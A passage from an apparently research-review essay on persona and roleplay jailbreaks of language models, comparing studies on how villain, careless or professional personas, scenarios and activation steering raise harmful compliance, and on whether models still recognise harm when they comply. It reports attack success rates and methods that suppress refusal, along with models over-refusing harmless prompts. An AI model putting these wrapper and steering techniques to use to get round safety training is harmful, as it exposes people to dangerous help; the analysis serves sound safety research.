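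The study attributes its result to safety training, but subtle schemers may simply be harder to play than heroes. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*. They tested five models on 211 characters with profiles of similar length and detail, and all five played the immoral characters worse. They also compared OLMo-3.1-32B before and after a stage of preference training. Its fidelity score rose slightly for moral characters, from 15.88 to 16.67, but fell from 13.44 to 7.01 for immoral ones. The norms that developers train into the default persona thus seem to persist when the model plays someone else.

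Jun and colleagues also rewrote moral characters as immoral and immoral characters as moral, to check that the characters' morals caused the difference. In one model, making moral characters immoral cut the overall role-play score by 22 points, while the reverse change raised it by only 3. Without rewriting, that model's scores for the two groups differed by about 8 points. The direction of the changes supports their explanation, but the size of the 22-point drop suggests that the rewriting also damaged the profiles in some other way.

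A model that plays a villain badly can still give harmful help. A burglar in a story can be an implausible character and still explain correctly how to open a safe. In MD-Trace, Qwen3-32b and DeepSeek-v3.2 complied with most requests when they played villains. The default persona's norms may therefore affect how a character schemes and speaks without stopping the model from answering.

In *RoleCDE*, Lai, Song and colleagues (2026) studied models' choices rather than their acting. They gave 17 models 23,871 dilemmas in which a role's values conflicted with ordinary ethical ones. The models had to choose one side and explain why. Most of the roles were unremarkable, such as a trade compliance officer deciding whether to report a minor problem that could delay an urgent shipment.

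Only five of the 17 models chose the role's values more than half the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 12.6% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 58.5%. Making the dilemmas harder changed little. On this evidence, most models keep to the default persona's values when those of an ordinary role conflict with them.

However, Lai and colleagues told GPT-4o to write values for the role that opposed the ethical ones. Many real compliance officers would report the problem because they take compliance seriously. A model that reported it might therefore have been following its interpretation of the role, even though the benchmark counted this as departing from the role.

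Both studies tested DeepSeek-v3.2. It chose the role's values in only 23.0% of Lai and colleagues' dilemmas, but it complied with 74.7% of harmful requests when it played MD-Trace's villains. A famous villain probably makes a set of norms much more salient than a job description does. The dilemmas also require the model to weigh two courses of action explicitly, whereas it can answer a request without doing so.

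Personas change the moral opinions that models express. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, had 15 models answer a 30-question moral questionnaire as each of 100 characters. Changing the character shifted the answers by a similar amount in every model, at most 1.6 times as much in one model as in another. How consistently a model answered as the same character varied about 33-fold between models, almost entirely according to model family. Costa and colleagues infer that pre-training gives models much the same capacity to take on a moral outlook, while post-training determines how steadily they hold it. If so, the large differences in attack success in MD-Trace probably depend less on whether a model can adopt a villain's outlook than on how it behaves after adopting one.

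### Roles that loosen restraint without bad morals

The best evidence that personas loosen restraints in general comes from characters with no reason to approve of harm. In Bose's experiment on dividing points between groups, a cooperative persona and a sceptical one both sharply reduced refusals. The model seems to have taken in these short descriptions, because they pushed its behaviour to opposite extremes in another of Bose's tests. When a scripted peer asked for a favour that required a sacrifice, the model agreed 100% of the time with the cooperative persona and almost never with the sceptical one.

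However, the bare-name control that Bose calls for is still missing. The task was also harmless, so even a clear answer might not apply to dangerous requests.

Li and colleagues used about 380 harmful requests. They wrote 24 personas from combinations of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), along with a neutral prompt. The table shows attack success rates for some of them when the researchers assigned the persona by prompt.

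| Persona | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.3% | 10.7% | 2.8% | 4.3% |
| Agreeable | 2.7% | 7.0% | 10.2% | 10.3% |
| Conscientious and agreeable | 3.7% | 12.3% | 7.5% | 6.8% |
| Conscientious, agreeable and calm | 14.7% | 47.8% | 37.2% | 43.5% |
| Introverted | 20.9% | 13.8% | 16.7% | 16.5% |
| Careless | 41.4% | 42.0% | 35.2% | 47.0% |
| Psychopathic | 27.6% | 53.3% | 38.3% | 48.3% |

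Across the four models, attack success was higher with a persona than with the neutral prompt in 94 of 96 comparisons. Even introversion, which has no obvious connection with morals, raised it in every model, which looks like a general loosening of restraints. The size of the increase still depended heavily on the persona, and the order of danger was similar across the four models. But that order only partly follows the personas' morals. Carelessness was about as dangerous as psychopathy, and adding calmness to a conscientious, agreeable character made it far more dangerous, which neither view explains.

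The neutral prompt is also an imperfect control because it described the model as a helpful AI assistant, while the other prompts described it as a person. The comparison therefore both takes the model out of the assistant role and gives it traits. A prompt describing a person with average traits would separate these changes, and would serve much the same purpose as Bose's bare name.

These results seem to conflict with MD-Trace, in which paragons made every model safer than it was without a persona. One reason may be that most of the models in MD-Trace started with much higher attack success, so a good character had more room to reduce it. Another may be that agreeable or well-organised characters aren't necessarily principled. A kind, tidy person may have no firm view about helping someone write malware, but Superman does. Both results would make sense if leaving the default persona weakened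 restraint and only a character with strong principles made up for the loss.

*Persistent Personas?* supports parts of both views. It tested seven models as eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the sarcastic teenager Juno MacGuff, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. It found more compliance with harmful requests early in a conversation, along with more refusals of harmless ones. The personas answered more unsafe questions than the default persona did in every category except discrimination.

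Some of the extra refusals clearly came from the character. When someone asked where Minnie Mouse lives, Gemini-2.5-flash, playing Juno, replied that she was not a Disney character's personal assistant. Without a persona, the model described Minnie's cartoon neighbourhood. A simple loss of restraint cannot explain Juno's answer.

The increase in harmful compliance is harder to interpret, because the main results average over all eight characters. A few villains could have caused much of the increase. That would fit *The Rise of Darkness*, in which Tang, Chen and colleagues trace the conflict between safety and convincing role-play partly to the combination of villainous characters and risky questions. Whichever characters were responsible, the models returned to default behaviour in longer conversations, which suggests that the assigned character had displaced the default persona's restraint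 without destroying it.

### A good character that becomes dangerous when steered

Li and colleagues also produced the same personas by steering the models along directions for the relevant traits. In Llama-3.1-8B, the conscientious, agreeable persona had an attack success rate of 3.7% when prompted and 81.8% when steered. That was the highest rate among the steered personas, above that of one combining narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness.

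Li and colleagues tested whether the difference in attack success arose only because steering expressed the character more strongly than prompting did. They chose the steering strength that best matched prompting in how strongly the traits showed in answers to everyday questions, and the difference remained. They also report that the harmful answers were coherent, so the result doesn't come from a judge mistaking gibberish for compliance.

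Their partial explanation is that the conscientiousness direction in Llama points somewhat away from the refusal direction. Adding conscientiousness therefore moves the model away from refusal, even though a conscientious person would be more likely to object. This is literally a loss of restraint, and the character's norms play no part in it.

The effect depends on the model. It recurred in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, where attack success was 60.0% with the same steered character, compared with 28.8% for the neutral baseline. In Gemma-3-27B, attack success was about 10% to 12% whichever character the steering was meant to create.

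Persona attacks use prompts, which affect a model very differently from steering. In the layers of Llama that Li and colleagues considered most important for safety, the activations from two ways of prompting a persona had cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.92, compared with only 0.11 to 0.20 between prompting and steering. The steering results therefore show that a model can lose its restraint without taking on bad norms, but not that persona prompts work this way. Zhong and Li's steering experiment has the same limitation.

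## Whether the model still recognises harm when it complies

A persona attack might succeed because the model no longer recognises the request as harmful. It could then comply even if its restraints were intact and it had not adopted a villain's norms. Researchers have tested this by looking inside models for signs that they still recognise the harm.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found may also carry some recognition of harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished recognition of harm from refusal by reading activations at two tokens in a prompt. The first is the last token of the user's request. The second is the last token before the answer, which is the last of the markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. These markers are the same whatever the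 user asks, but the model processes them after the whole request, so their activations can carry information about how it will answer.

Harm and refusal usually go together, so Zhao and colleagues studied cases where a model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. They compared the model's internal representations of these requests with two clusters, one of harmful requests it refused and one of harmless requests it accepted. At the end of the request, the accepted harmful requests lay closer to the refused harmful cluster. Just before the answer, they lay closer to the accepted harmless cluster. The refused harmless requests showed the reverse pattern. The representation at the end of the request therefore seems to track whether the request is harmful, and the one just before the answer seems to track whether the model will refuse it.

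Each place yields its own direction, and Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two in Llama 2. But adding either direction makes models refuse harmless requests, so a rise in refusals can't show that one of them represents harm. To test whether one does, they added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request about making a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

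This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model judges a request. It is weaker evidence about the refusal direction, because refusals can begin with "No". Adding the refusal direction also produced "No" on a dangerous request, where the right answer was "Certainly", so the direction may favour refusing words whatever the question.

Zhao and colleagues then looked at three kinds of jailbreak: text added after the request, persuasion, and prompt templates. The refusal signal was low overall, but the harmfulness signal stayed strong for some prompts. In those cases the model apparently recognised the harm and answered anyway. However, none of the three kinds isolates the effect of a persona, and other attacks may still hide the harm from the model.

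Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, repeated the test on 15 open models, using requests that some models refused and others answered. Suppose that, in a set of requests, model A refuses exactly the ones model B answers. If a score depends only on the request, and a request A refuses outscores one A answers 60% of the time, then a request B refuses outscores one B answers 40% of the time, and the two shares add up to 1. If each model's score follows its own decisions, the shares add up to more than 1. When the score was the model's own probability of opening with a refusal, the sum exceeded 1 by 0.45 to 0.49. In this and related tests, the signal at the end of the request was largely independent of the model's decision, while the signal just before the answer followed it.

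The split holds up, but the signal at the request is less impressive than it first seemed. It weakened when Mishra and colleagues used reworded prompts. On those prompts, a simple word-frequency classifier ranked harm better than Zhao and colleagues' original method did in every model, and more flexible probes only matched classifiers that didn't use the models' activations. "Recognition" in these studies may therefore mean little more than detecting wording typical of harmful requests, which a model could easily still do under a persona.

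The connection between recognition and refusal also varies by model. In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) estimated a recognition direction and a refusal direction in three models. The two directions were nearly opposite in the early layers and almost unrelated in the deep ones. The researchers then added the recognition direction while the models answered 100 ambiguous prompts, such as the openings of innocent stories, and counted how often the models gave them a sinister reading.

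| Model | Sinister readings before | Sinister readings after | Share of the latter that were refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 42% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 27% | 74% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 96% | 93.8% |

When Mistral and Qwen recognised a prompt as harmful, they nearly always refused. Llama usually wrote something dark and added a warning. That may be reasonable, since a menacing story is not in itself a reason to refuse, but it shows that a model can recognise harm without refusing, even when no jailbreak is used.

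### Following the signal through a roleplay prompt

The work described above does not concern personas, but Chowdhury and colleagues looked for the same split in roleplay prompts. They tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 920 harmful requests from the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks. Their four roleplay prompts cast the model as a professional who studies attacks or security breaches, such as a threat analyst. The models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the requests without roleplay, depending on the model and benchmark, and 0% to 10.4% with it, averaged over the four prompts.

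To follow the harm signal, they used the harmless partner that they had written for each request. They averaged the activations for the harmful requests and subtracted the average for their partners. Call the resulting contrast r when the requests stand alone and d when they are inside the wrapper. The score is

score = (d · r) / (r · r)

A score of 1 means the contrast is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means none of it remains along that direction. Chowdhury and colleagues call the score *harmfulness retention* when they measure it over the request's tokens, and *refusal transfer* when they measure it over the markers that open the answer.

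Suppose r is (3, 4) at both places, and that inside the wrapper d is (2, 3.5) at the request and (1, 0) at the start of the answer. Retention is then (6 + 14) / 25 = 0.8, and transfer is 3 / 25 = 0.12. Transfer is low because the contrast has shrunk to a fifth of its length, from 5 to 1, and has turned, so that its cosine with r is 0.6. Multiplying 0.2 by 0.6 gives the transfer of 0.12.

The figures were similar across models. The table shows average scores in the last quarter of the layers for AdvBench requests that the model refused without a wrapper. It separates requests that the model stopped refusing inside the wrapper from those it still refused.

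| Model | Retention, refusal lost | Retention, refusal kept | Transfer, refusal lost | Transfer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.76 | none kept | 0.07 | none kept |

Retention was about the same whether or not the model kept refusing, so a failure to recognise harm does not explain why some attacks succeeded. Transfer was lower when the attack worked. The same pattern appeared with the HarmBench requests and in a stricter analysis that used one reference contrast for both groups and excluded wrappers with few refusals. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern "safety-relay attenuation", where the relay is the supposed link from recognising harm to refusing.

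Transfer was only about 0.3 even where the models still refused, so they can evidently refuse with a fraction of the usual signal. The attack seems to work by reducing that signal further. Letting Qwen3 reason before answering made little difference, and it still refused at most 0.5% of the wrapped requests.

Retention is high partly because these models process text from left to right, so instructions that come after the request cannot change the activations at the request itself. Only the persona and the scenario, which come before it, could have changed them. Retention of 0.75 to 0.80 suggests that they weakened the contrast but left most of it in place. This figure is an average over many requests, so it could hide a minority that the model misread.

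Low transfer is hard to interpret because it measures the contrast between harmful and harmless requests, which shrinks if the wrapper makes either kind look more like the other. There is some reason to suspect that it makes harmless requests look more harmful, since a scenario about an attack can evidently draw out harmful material even when the request inside it is innocent. With the scenario and response instructions in place, the judge model found harmful content in between 32% and 43% of the answers to the *harmless* AdvBench requests.

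Another flaw in the comparison is that, for Llama and the two Qwen models, the plain prompts included a system message (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) describing the model as a helpful assistant, but the wrapped prompts did not. The roleplay condition therefore added a role and removed a reminder of the default persona. On the restraint-removal view, removing the reminder might by itself lower refusal. Gemma, which accepts no system messages, still showed the pattern, with retention of 0.80 and transfer of 0.11. The pattern can therefore arise without the change in system message, but Gemma's results do not show how much that change contributed in the other models.

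### Putting the signal back

If the weakened signal causes the harmful answers, restoring it should bring refusal back. Chowdhury and colleagues took the difference between the plain and wrapped contrasts and added it to the activations at the start of the answer, without changing the prompt. In Llama, the best version of this repair restored every lost refusal under all four wrappers. Removing the contrast from plain requests made the models refuse less. The activations at the start of the answer therefore influence refusal.

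These results are best cases, because the researchers computed each repair from the same requests they tested it on and report the strongest result from many combinations of layer and strength. In Qwen3, the repair raised refusal by 99.2 percentage points under one wrapper and by 0.2 under another.

A related steering experiment moved the activations back towards their average without the scenario, using one set of requests to compute the edit and another to test it. Harmful compliance fell by 54.5 points in Llama and 71.7 in Gemma, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 33.5 and 87.4 points. Some of those extra refusals may have been warranted, given how often the wrapped harmless requests produced harmful content. Still, the edited Gemma refused nearly everything, so the edit restored refusal without making it depend on whether a request was harmful.

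### How much of a persona attack is the persona

All of these results concern complete wrappers or their scenarios. Chowdhury and colleagues tested the parts in every combination, keeping the policy on system messages the same, and found that the persona mattered less than the rest. The table gives averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5.

| Parts around the request | Harmful compliance | Refusal |
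|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Response instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

The persona raised harmful compliance by less than 4 points on its own, by 31 when the scenario was already present, and by 14 when the scenario and instructions were both present. (Including Qwen3 lowers the last figure to the 12.4 points mentioned earlier.) Because the persona's effect depends on which other parts are present, one fair way to divide the total is to average each part's effect over the six orders in which the three can be added. The persona then accounts for about 15 of the 66 points between the bare request and the full wrapper, the scenario for 24 and the instructions for 27.

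The judge marked 16% of all the answers as doubtful. If every doubtful or unclassified label were wrong in whichever way shifted the estimate most, the persona's effect of 12.4 points could be anywhere from −26.5 to +46.3. Errors are unlikely to line up this way, but only the larger effects of the scenario and the instructions would keep the same sign if they did.

Taken at face value, the small effect of the persona alone counts against the idea that a model loses its restraint as soon as it adopts a persona. It fits norm salience fairly well, since a threat analyst has no particular wish to help with an attack. But Chowdhury and colleagues measured the effect of a respectable job, and other characters can have a larger effect. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, a villain persona raised attack success in Qwen3-32b by 32 points without any scenario.

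The persona has a much larger effect alongside a scenario, which suggests that it needs a relevant task to have much effect. If a prompt assigns the role of threat analyst but includes no threat to analyse, the model may answer much as it would without the persona. It is hard to say whether the combination works by making the character's norms salient or by giving the request a legitimate purpose, because these professional roles do both.

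Some attacks that people call roleplay may therefore depend little on a character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* counts a prompt as a persona jailbreak only if it works by changing the model's understanding of the assistant's personality and constraints. It classifies requests framed as historical research or fiction separately. By that definition, much of what made Chowdhury and colleagues' wrappers effective was not the persona.

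The researchers also studied how the scenario works inside Llama. Three attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another, accounted for a large share of the scenario's effect. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with those from prompts without the scenario, harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points. They suspected that the heads respond to the difference between acting out a scene and analysing it, which would have come close to detecting that the model had taken on a role. Swapping outputs between acting and analysing prompts did change harmful compliance, but so did swapping them between two analysing prompts with different wording. The heads therefore probably respond to something else in the wording.

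### A persona that blocks refusal

Zhong and Li studied the persona without the scenario. Steering Llama-3.1-8B towards a compliant persona cut its refusal rate from 97.4% to 1.6%. When they then removed the persona direction from the model's activations, the rate rose to 96.8%.

That recovery is weaker evidence than it seems, because they removed the direction at the same layer where they had added it, which largely cancels the steering before the rest of the model can respond. In a harder test, they removed the direction two layers later. Refusals recovered to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there left them at 1.6%. Four layers later, the recovery was only 49.8%. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering cut refusals from 69.0% to 31.9%, and removing the direction two layers later brought them back to 75.7%. The effect therefore depends on this particular direction and is reversible for a few layers.

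Zhong and Li argue that the steered model still computes a refusal, partly from another experiment in which they also added the refusal direction. In Llama, adding it at a late layer brought refusals back to 42.8%, but adding it well before the persona direction brought them back to only 2.6%. They reason that if boosting refusal early has so little effect, something later must be blocking it.

Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, flagged 98.1% of the answers produced with the early boost as unsafe. But a second judge, which rated the answers' harmful detail from 0 to 3, gave them an average of 0.01. This mismatch suggests that the two edits together had disrupted the model. Zhong and Li accept that an early boost may cause a separate kind of failure, and base their argument on the removal experiment. That experiment supports the claim that a persona direction can block refusal, but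 provides less evidence about whether the model had already computed a refusal.

Many of the steered Llama's answers to harmful requests were degenerate, but its answers to 50 harmless prompts all remained coherent, so the steering had not ruined the model in general. The harmful requests may have produced nonsense because a remaining tendency to refuse conflicted with the push to comply, but nobody has tested that. The degenerate category is also loose, since it includes any answer that neither refused nor counted as harmful. Without steering, 25.9% of Qwen's answers fell into it.

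To make the compliant persona, Zhong and Li contrasted instructions to answer every question fully with instructions to be evasive, lecture the user and refuse. The resulting direction must therefore largely represent willingness to answer. Unlike a gangster or nurse persona, which has views about particular acts, this persona's only norm is to answer. One could describe the steering as making that norm salient or as removing a restraint, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two.

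The steering result does bear on one version of the restraint-removal view, which holds that refusal weakens as the model moves away from the default persona. The compliant direction had a cosine of 0.10 with the Assistant Axis in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, so the steering pushed the models slightly towards the assistant. A model can apparently stop refusing while keeping the assistant persona, perhaps by becoming a more obliging assistant.

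The compliant direction also had a cosine of −0.18 with the refusal direction in Llama. Zhong and Li consider this too small for the steering to have worked simply by cancelling refusal. But a push of length 10 in the compliant direction still reduces the refusal signal by 1.8, and strong steering could reduce it substantially, so some cancellation may well have contributed.

### Attacks that change how the model reads the request

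Other studies suggest that some attacks do interfere with recognition. In an early one, *Who's Asking?* (2024), Ghandeharioun and colleagues used prompting and steering to change a model's picture of its user, rather than the character the model itself played. They found that some user personas made the model much more willing to give harmful answers, because they led it to interpret dangerous questions more charitably. For example, a model might treat a question about the lethal dose of a drug as harmless if it takes the user to be a nurse.

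A persona attack can have the same effect, because its scenario often implies who is asking and why. If the reader in the bookseller's shop had said that she finished the novel last week and only wanted to talk about it, naming the murderer would no longer spoil anything. The model would be answering a different request, and we could explain its answer without a loss of restraint or a taste for gossip.

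*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) tested whether jailbreaks lower the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction. Some did, but an attack that cast the model as an evil confidant seemed to lower it less in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. That attack still succeeded 96.88% of the time. The result covers only one attack on one model, though the attack is closer to a pure persona attack than most. As evidence that its direction represented harmfulness, the study showed that adding it made models refuse harmless questions. Zhao and colleagues later found that adding the refusal direction does the same, so the measure may combine harmfulness and refusal.

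The main evidence that a model can fail to recognise harm when it complies comes from *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven kinds of jailbreak on five older models from the Llama and Vicuna families. He and colleagues trained probes to distinguish harmful prompts from safe ones, then applied them to jailbreak prompts. The probes classified most jailbreaks as safe in roughly the first ten layers. In Llama-2-7B, they classified some jailbreaks, including one that sets the request in a fictional scenario, as safe at every layer, and others as harmful by the final layers. He and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks work by making the model misperceive harmful prompts as safe.

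That conclusion seems to contradict the high retention that Chowdhury and colleagues found, but the two studies took their readings at different places. The probes that He and colleagues used read the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found the signal for refusal rather than harm. He and colleagues also checked which words each probe's direction makes more likely. For two of the three types of probe, these were words such as "Sure" at the "safe" end and "Sorry" at the "harmful" end. These probes may therefore have detected whether the model was about to agree, in which case a successful jailbreak would look safe almost by definition.

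The early layers, where the probes classified nearly all the attacks as safe, are not much help either. In Llama-2-7B, the probes approached 99% accuracy only from about the tenth layer onwards, so their earlier classifications are the least reliable. JailbreakScope doesn't show whether the models recognised harm. Probing the same attacks at the end of the request would be the obvious way to find out.

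The study is more informative about whether an attack weakens the push to refuse or outweighs it. He and colleagues identified the attention heads that most promote refusing words and those that most promote agreeing words. Under the fictional-scenario attack, the agreeing heads reached at least 87% of their normal level for safe prompts in all five models. The refusing heads fell to about a tenth of their normal level for harmful prompts in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, but stayed at 70% to 76% in the other three models.

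The same fiction thus seems to have weakened restraint in two models and mostly outweighed it in three. The first result resembles deindividuation, and the second the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described. The measure is crude, since the refusing heads in Llama-3-8B reached 56% of that level even on safe prompts, but it suggests that the answer may differ between models that respond similarly to an attack.

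### Why intact recognition fits both views

On balance, the evidence suggests that models usually still recognise harm during roleplay, at least in the weak sense that these probes measure. Persona attacks are therefore unlikely to work mainly by disguising the request. This evidence does not settle whether personas remove restraints or make other norms salient, because the model would be expected to recognise harm in either case.

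On the norm-salience view, a character may need to recognise harm to behave as it does. For example, an indiscreet bookseller can enjoy giving away the murderer's name only if they know it is a secret.

Weak transfer also fits both views. The signal at the start of the answer largely reflects the decision to refuse, which the persona changes under either view. Chowdhury and colleagues have therefore shown where in the prompt the change appears, but not whether it comes from a weakened restraint or from the character's own norms.

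The same two scores could distinguish the views if researchers applied them to characters with different morals, such as a villain and a paragon. Retention should stay high for both. If any role loosens restraint, transfer should be low for both, but if the model follows the character's norms, transfer should be low for the villain and stay high for the paragon. The existing wrappers can't provide this comparison because they also differ in their scenarios and instructions. In Llama, average transfer for AdvBench requests that lost their refusal ranged from 0.06 under the military wrapper to 0.26 under the historical one, but neither character is a villain or a paragon.

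## Whether the model's preferences change with the character

A model that recognises harm under a persona might still treat it as a reason to refuse, give it no weight, or even count it in the request's favour. The last two can lead to the same harmful answer. To tell them apart, researchers have looked for a character's traits and preferences in models' activations.

### Directions for character traits

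Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, and Lambert explains how researchers find them. They start with the name and a short description of a trait, such as sycophancy. Another language model writes pairs of instructions, one calling for the trait and one suppressing it, and the model under study answers questions under both. The persona vector is the difference between the model's mean activations for the two sets of answers. Arditi and colleagues used the same calculation to find the refusal direction, but here the activations come from the tokens of the model's answers.

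The method needs little data. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues generated 100 answers per persona and kept those that a judge model rated as coherent and consistent with the instruction. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies the method to 53 traits.

Steering with a persona vector changes a model's behavior by degrees. Adding a small amount of the evil vector makes the model's advice slightly less ethical, a larger amount makes it suggest manipulation, and a very large amount makes it produce extreme content with apparent enthusiasm. Subtracting the vector suppresses the trait. Researchers can also monitor the trait by measuring how far the activation at the last token of a prompt lies along the vector. According to Lambert, this measurement predicts how strongly the trait will show in the answer before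 the model starts writing it.

A high reading on the evil vector would show that a persona prompt had moved the model towards evil in some sense, but not which norms it had adopted, because the vector measures the strength of a trait and norms concern particular acts. Similarly, two booksellers could have the same score for indiscretion even if one would reveal both the endings of novels and customers' addresses, and the other only the endings.

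The vector can also mix norms with restraint. Answers written under an instruction to be harmless may well contain more refusals and warnings than evil ones, and subtracting one set from the other would put some of that difference into the vector. Steering could then both add malice and weaken refusal. The compliant direction that Zhong and Li used has a similar problem.

Prompts also have effects that trait vectors don't reproduce. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), vectors for the Big Five traits reliably shifted answers to questionnaires and forced choices, but explicit personality cues in the prompt consistently overrode the vectors. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that prompting a model to adopt a persona produces very different activations from steering it toward one.

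Moskvoretskii and colleagues also traced when persona vectors form, using training snapshots of the open model OLMo-3 7B. The vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training, and those early vectors still steered the finished chat model. The evil vector's effect fell only during preference training. These findings fit the persona selection model and the restraint-removal view about equally well. Post-training could be selecting one of the characters the model has already learnt, or suppressing a disposition that formed early.

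### A probe for preferences

The researchers behind *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* came closer to measuring norms, because they studied what a model chooses to do. They showed Gemma-3-27B two tasks at a time and had it choose one to complete. The pool of 6,000 tasks included ordinary user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. From the choices they calculated a utility for each task, a number that is higher for tasks the model tends to prefer. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utility from the activation at the token that closes the user's message:

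predicted utility = w · x + b

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Both w and b are fixed after training, so the prediction can change only if the activation does. Suppose activations have two entries, w = (1, −1) and b = 0. A harmless task with the activation (4, 1) scores 3, and a harmful one with (1, 4) scores −3. If a persona changes these activations to (2, 3) and (3, 2), the same probe gives −1 and 1, so the harmful task now scores higher.

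The probe was trained only on choices made by the default persona. Its predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 on new tasks and 0.83 on topics left out of training. The probe also detected small changes in taste. In one test, the researchers edited one sentence of a ten-sentence biography so that the character either loved or disliked the subject of one task. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the edit had a larger effect on the probe's prediction for that task than for any of the other 49.

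To test the effect of an evil persona (a sadist), the researchers matched 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics. They supplied an answer that complied with each request and read the probe at the end of the answer. The table shows the average probe score for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones.

| Probe | Default persona | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
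| Trained on a text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

As a control, the researchers trained a second probe to predict the same utilities from the output of the text encoder, a separate model that turns a passage into a list of numbers summarising its content. If the wording of the conversation were enough to cause the reversal, this probe should have reversed too. It did not, although it was able to reverse in other cases. For example, its scores for true and false statements switched places when a prompt told the model to lie.

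The encoder's gap still shrank by about two-thirds under the evil persona, so wording alone may explain much of the narrowing in Gemma, though not the reversal. The reversal is also modest, since the evil persona's gap in favour of harm is a quarter the size of the default persona's gap against it.

The timing of the reversal is a bigger problem for explaining persona attacks, because the reversal had not yet happened at the end of the user's message. A model usually has to decide whether to refuse before it writes the answer, so a preference for harm that appears only after the character has done the harmful task cannot explain why the model complied.

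### What personas share

The researchers then compared seven personas in Gemma: the default persona, the sadist, the introspective AI character Aura, a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian and a slacker. They measured each persona's utilities from its own choices.

A probe trained on the default persona predicted the utilities of all six other personas better than the default persona's own utilities did, which suggests that it had learnt more than what the default persona likes. For example, the default persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the sadist's, while the probe's predictions had a correlation of +0.24 with them. Across all seven personas, the probes beat this baseline in all 42 combinations of training persona and test persona.

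The personas therefore seem to share part of how Gemma represents a task as attractive, but differ in which tasks they prefer. This is close to what the norm-salience view requires. If the evil persona had only switched off the default persona's evaluations, the probe should have detected little in the evil persona.

But the overlap is partial, since a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the sadist's utilities. Each probe's predictions were also biased towards the preferences of the persona it was trained on. There was no particular bias towards the default persona, and so no sign of a hidden assistant whose preferences persist under every role.

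Transfer nearly disappeared when the researchers trained Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist instead of prompting it. The correlations between the probes' predictions and the measured utilities were −0.10 in one direction and 0.05 in the other, compared with about 0.4 to 0.7 for typical pairs of prompted personas. But in Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the ordinary model beat the baseline for all eleven trained characters, including one trained to hide malice in apparently helpful advice. The researchers suggest that smaller models may compress different characters' preferences into a shared space, while larger ones keep them separate. If so, the sharing found in Gemma could be weaker in the largest current models.

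### Steering preferences without changing the prompt

The probe's weights also give a direction for steering. Adding it to the first task's tokens and subtracting it from the second's made Gemma choose the first task about 99% of the time, and reversing the signs reduced that to about 1%. Steering worked almost as well under the other personas, and could even make the sadist choose a helpful task over a harmful one. If the direction merely strengthened obedience to the persona prompt, it should have favoured the harmful task.

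The effect of steering whole answers depended on the persona. Steering made the sadist more sadistic and the contrarian more contrarian. On questions about the character, a judge model's rating of the sadist's evilness rose from 3.14 to 4.9. The default persona's rating stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale, however strongly the researchers steered it.

The results for harmful requests, in the paper's appendix, matter more for persona attacks. Without steering, Gemma complied with none of the harmful requests under the evil persona, even though the same prompt had changed which tasks it chose. In one transcript, the researchers asked it what makes a life meaningful, and it declined to play the sadist and recommended connection and growth. A prompt can therefore give a model a villain's preferences without getting it to help with harm.

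Steering then raised compliance under the evil persona to 95%. The researchers attribute this to the model expressing the evil character more strongly. But the same amount of steering also greatly raised the default persona's compliance, to 45%, without making it at all evil, so the character cannot fully explain the increase. Without steering, the evil prompt had no effect on compliance. These results fit a mixed account, in which a villain's preferences make harmful answers more likely once something has weakened refusal.

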